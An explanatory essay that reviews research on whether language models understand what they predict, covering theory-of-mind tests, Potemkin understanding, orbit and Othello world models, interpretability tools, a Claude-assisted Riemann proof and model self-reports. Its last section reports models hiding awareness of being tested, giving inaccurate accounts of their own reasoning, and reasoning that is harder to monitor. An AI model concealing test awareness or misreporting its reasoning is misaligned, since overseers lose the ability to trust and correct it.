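The opposing inference is that if text depends on what it is about, a very good predictor of text may have to model what the text is about. Suppose that in a story Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room. Ben moves them to a coat pocket, Anna comes back, and the next words are "she looked in the". To predict the next word well in thousands of such stories, told in different ways, a predictor would seem to need some record of what Anna saw.

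Both the sceptic's and the optimist's inferences need an extra assumption. The sceptic argues that training didn't require the concept and so didn't produce it, while the optimist argues that the concept would help and so training produced it. A rule that always names the first hiding place would also answer "drawer", and it would be wrong only if Anna had been watching through the window.

*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) tested models on stories like this, where predicting what a character does depends on what the character knows. Most models did little better than chance. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 0.7, and people scored 0.92. When models had to judge whether a story was logically consistent, where guessing would score 0.5, GPT-5 scored 0.58 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68. Some models gave mostly the same answer whatever the story. The best models' written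 reasoning suggests that they considered what characters knew, but not reliably. These were leading models in late 2025, and companies have since released several stronger ones.

### Right definitions, wrong examples

If a student can define a haiku correctly, a teacher will usually assume that the student can also recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, set out why this works for people and may not work for models. They treat an understanding of a concept as a function $f$ that marks every relevant string, such as a definition or an example, as valid or invalid. The correct function is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of functions that people might have. A set of questions $S$ is a good test for people if

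$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^* .$$

Such small sets exist because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get the definition and every example wrong in the same way. But if a model's $f$ can be outside $\mathcal{F}_h$, passing the same questions doesn't guarantee that it will answer the others correctly. MNIST would be a good test of whether people can read digits, because no person who labels 10,000 digits correctly follows the corner rule.

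Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2 percent of the definitions right. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, the researchers then had it judge whether examples were genuine, write examples of its own, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The classification figures here are plain shares of wrong answers, half the published values, which count guessing as 1:

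| Task, after a correct definition | Wrong, all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify examples (guessing: 50%) | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Write an example | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit an example | 40% | 29% | 52% |

In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that they didn't.

Many web pages define a haiku, so a model's correct definition is weak evidence of understanding. As with a good score on a contaminated benchmark, the model may have seen the answer in training. The results count more strongly against inferring one ability from another. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider convergent validity particularly relevant to language models. It requires tests of the same ability to agree with one another, and here they don't agree well.

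The models classified examples much better than chance, so the study doesn't show that they had no grasp of the concepts. It also has no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, and they print some convincing examples. But some of the classification questions were about whether Reddit posts showed a particular psychological bias, and careful people might well disagree about those.

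Mancoridis and colleagues also prompted each model to write an example or a non-example and then, in a separate query, to classify it as one or the other. GPT-4o's answers conflicted in about 32 percent of cases, and those of o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, in under 2 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the seven at writing examples, but its answers conflicted nearly as often as GPT-4o's. So a model can be fairly good at producing instances of a concept and poor at recognising them, which would be odd in a person.

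All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. More recent evidence suggests that the general problem persisted. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (July 2026) introduced errors into correct definitions and asked models to find the faulty ones. All the models missed the same 69 faulty definitions, 62 of which had a structural fault, such as a missing phrase. One correct definition said that a standby part takes over after a failure "in a primary element", and the altered version left those words out.

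Reasoning at length didn't always help. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one of the other models rejected. The paper suggests that the models' wide knowledge lets them fill in what is missing without detecting the omission. A software engineer reading quickly might do the same. In other cases, a model's written reasoning mentioned the fault, but the model still accepted the definition. That explanation fits these cases less well, because the model had already produced the information it needed.

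### Planets without gravity

Kepler could predict the planets' paths from the shapes of their orbits. Newton later explained those shapes with a law that also covered falling apples and the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan worked on both this study and the one on definitions, so the two are not fully independent.

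A network of 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million solar systems simulated using Newton's laws. Each system was written out as a sequence of positions, and the network learned to predict the next position, just as a language model predicts the next token. On new solar systems, its $R^2$, a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

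To find out what the network had learned besides positions, Vafa and colleagues gave it a little training on a related task and watched how it filled in the rest. They call this an inductive bias probe. A network that has organised its knowledge around masses, distances and velocities should need only a few examples to pick up any quantity that depends on them in a simple way. The force between a planet and its sun is such a quantity:

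$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance and $G$ is a constant. After further training on known forces, the network predicted the others badly. The researchers then used a program that searches for a short formula to fit the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance at all. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search recovered the correct law every time.

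That comparison favours the simple method. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the network could hardly have learned it from a list of positions, yet the force depends on it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this difficulty by including two known forces from every test system in the training. The masses don't change within a system, so one known force settles all the others:

$$F_2 = F_1\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}\right)^2 .$$

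The network still didn't follow this pattern. Neither did a second network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion does reveal the masses, so the failure seems real. Like Kepler, the network can predict orbits very accurately, but what it learned is of little use for predicting forces.

This is good evidence that near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has learned a general law. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because the network was trained only on coordinates, with no text about gravity. A small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is more relevant to chatbots. For each of five solar systems, each model received the 450 positions of a planet and ten of the force values, and had to write out the remaining force values. The prompt described an orbiting planet but didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor.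 These models can state Newton's law on request, so their failure was in recognising it in unlabelled numbers and applying it. Some physics students would fail at that too, and models released since mid-2025 may do better.

### A board inside the network

The best-known evidence for the opposing inference comes from the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must enclose one or more opposing discs in a line, which turns them over. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, trained a small language model on lists of moves without giving it the rules or even the fact that there is a board. The model's vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where players can place a disc.

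In the main version the players chose at random among the legal moves, so there was no strategy to imitate. If ten moves are legal, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of 0.1, with a loss of $\ln 10$. Predicting well therefore means knowing which moves are legal, and that depends on the colour of every disc. The colours aren't given in the list of moves, and a disc's colour can change many times in a game. There are also far too many possible games to memorise.

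The model learned to predict legal moves almost without error. Kenneth Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's internal values. Their best probes were wrong about 2 percent of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time on a network with random weights. They also changed the internal values until the probe read a different colour on one square. The network then predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board, with an average of about 0.1 wrong moves, compared with 2.7 when the researchers left the values alone. This worked even for boards that no real game could produce, so the network can't have been recalling similar games.

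That is evidence that the network uses the information it contains, which a probe alone can't provide. It is also close to what Harding requires of a representation, because changing the pattern makes the network wrong about the real board in a predictable way.

The first study had to use small networks as probes because a weighted sum could not read the board well. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, found that a weighted sum is enough if the probe classifies discs as "the current player's" or "the opponent's" instead of black or white. The network represented the board from the point of view of whoever moves next. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) applied new probing methods to several language models, some of them already trained on ordinary text, and found similar board features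 across them.

Othello also appears in the study by Vafa and colleagues, with a less favourable result. They assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each of a set of boards, gave the network 100 labelled examples, and looked at how it labelled other lists of moves. A network that thinks in boards should give the same label to two lists that lead to the same board, and often different labels to lists that lead to different boards. Scores of 1 are perfect and 0 is uninformative:

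| Network | Treats the same board alike | Tells different boards apart |
|---|---|---|
| No training on Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained to predict moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Training on moves had made the network worse at telling boards apart. It was especially likely to confuse two boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained it to draw the whole board, it often put discs in the wrong places, but the board it drew allowed the same legal moves as the real one. To predict the next move, the network needs only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal. It receives the full list of moves played so far for each prediction, so it never has to store the rest of the board.

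In the same paper, however, Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to identify which colour had more discs. A network already trained to predict moves got 95.6 percent right, while one starting from random weights got 75.4 percent. So the first network had learned a good deal about the board from predicting moves, and it could use this after more training on the new task. But it didn't use the board by default when generalising from 100 examples.

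Together, the studies suggest that the models form and use real representations, but that these are partial and tied to the task that produced them. Other researchers describe the calculations of a model trained on Othello as a collection of separate rules of thumb. That doesn't contradict the findings of Kenneth Li and colleagues, because a network can work out the colour of each square by rough rules and still use the result.

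### Looking inside larger models

With Othello, the researchers knew in advance what to look for in the model, because the legal moves depend on the state of the board. No one has a comparable list of what to look for in a model trained on the web.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that measures, for each layer, how a slight change in the internal values would change what the model is about to output. The method averages these slopes, which are the kind that backpropagation computes, over many positions in many texts. The average links patterns in the layer to particular words, including words that the model doesn't output. For example, if somebody asks which currency people use in Osaka, a researcher would look for a pattern linked to "Japan" before the model answers "yen".

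The patterns found in this way make up a small part of the model's activity. According to Gurnee and colleagues, who changed the patterns as well as measuring them, the model can report them, call them up on request and use them in flexible reasoning, which is less true of the rest of its processing. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a refined version of the method that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning, though they ask readers to treat it as something mentioned at a lab meeting. Finding "Japan" as an intermediate step that affects the answer would be direct evidence against the idea that the model merely links Osaka to yen.

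Another method translates a model's internal values into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy describes a list of internal values in words, and the other tries to rebuild the list from the description. If the rebuilt list is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. This training doesn't force the descriptions to be true, and a language model can produce plausible sentences about anything, so the researchers checked their main findings by independent methods.

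Such checks matter because these tools can find structure where there is none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis found apparently significant brain activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar cases from machine learning, in which probes, other methods of finding features and even interventions produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends testing every explanation against specific alternatives. The first Othello study did part of this by also running its probes on a random network.

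Even the successful methods reveal only parts of a large model. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had moved away from its original aim of fully understanding how networks work, because this had proven difficult. Translating internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic uses such tools to monitor its models, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

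Cammarata is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Preliminary audits of one open model suggest that roughly 90 percent of its neurons have one main function, often with minor related ones, and that only 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found fewer than 2 percent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and the exact share depends on what counts as one function. Even if researchers knew what each neuron responds to, they would still have to work out how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

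Researchers can sometimes show that an internal state in a particular model represents a particular concept and affects the output. They can't yet establish whether a large model represents everything its answers seem to require.

### A proof that nobody had written

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros lie on a single line, except for some well-understood ones. On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that there was a four-page note but no paper. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

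The statement of the hypothesis came from Lean's standard mathematical library, where experts had already vetted it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), published the next day, certified that the code proves exactly that statement. The communities had compared the code with the statement using separate tools and run several independent proof checkers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a further check of all 175,187 files found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

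The model had no stored answer to return, because nobody had proved the hypothesis. A nearest-neighbour classifier returns a stored label, and a model can do much the same with a contaminated benchmark question. The result also cannot be a lucky guess, as a correct letter on a multiple-choice test can be, because the checkers would have rejected any invalid step.

Claude very probably combined methods and results that were already in its training data, since the proof draws on published theorems, as nearly every human proof does. If this still counts as learning correlates, then the term covers finding a long, valid and new argument, and the sceptical inference is much weaker. The version of that inference that says models only repeat or slightly vary what they have read is wrong.

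How far the ability extends is less clear. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude got far ahead near the end, so the proof is evidence of what the two could do together, and it doesn't show how many other problems they would have failed to solve. Mathematics also has checkers that reject wrong steps, so a system that can run one can discard its failures and keep what passes. It can't do this when judging whether a character in a story knows where her keys are. If a person had proved the Riemann hypothesis, we would assume they could also apply a definition, but Mancoridis and colleagues found that inference unsafe for models.

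The proof also doesn't show what Claude represented while finding it. Lean checks only the text of a proof and would accept the same text from any source. Even the ideas in the proof are not yet easy to read from it. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof for mathematicians, with help from several AI models. The 265-page draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove. It is hard to see how anything could produce such an argument without some internal state that serves as the concept of a zero of the zeta function. Experiments like those that researchers ran on Othello could test whether that state resembles a mathematician's concept and whether it works outside proofs.

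### Asking the model

A digit classifier outputs only ten probabilities, which don't explain why it labelled a smudge a 3. When asked about an answer, a text model can output an explanation that lists the features it used, gives a confidence level or describes the answer as a guess. These explanations are additional evidence because testers can compare them with the model's behaviour. For example, if a model's explanation for accepting a definition is that every part was present, testers can remove a part and see whether the answer changes.

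A model's explanation of its answer comes from the same training as everything else it writes, so it may not describe how the model reached that answer. The model learns how people explain themselves in pretraining, and later training favours the explanations that graders like. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model wrongly described the method people learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

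Answers to more general questions are even weaker evidence. By rewarding the answer it wanted, a company could train its model to say "I understand gravity" or "I only predict words" without changing how the model handles problems about planets.

Some of a model's reports about itself do track its internal states. In experiments described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, October 2025), researchers inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept in only about a fifth of the trials, but these reports could not have come from imitating human explanations, since the text given to the model contained no hint of what had been inserted. *A global workspace in language models* (Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) identifies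 a small part of Claude's activity that Claude can report. When asked what it is thinking about, Claude will name the concepts in that part. It is less able to report the rest, so "I don't know how I did that" may be an accurate answer.

A model can also leave out something that its internal state contains. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where its internal values indicated that it was being tested, but it never mentioned this. The reasoning that models write before an answer is also becoming a less complete record of how they reached it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.
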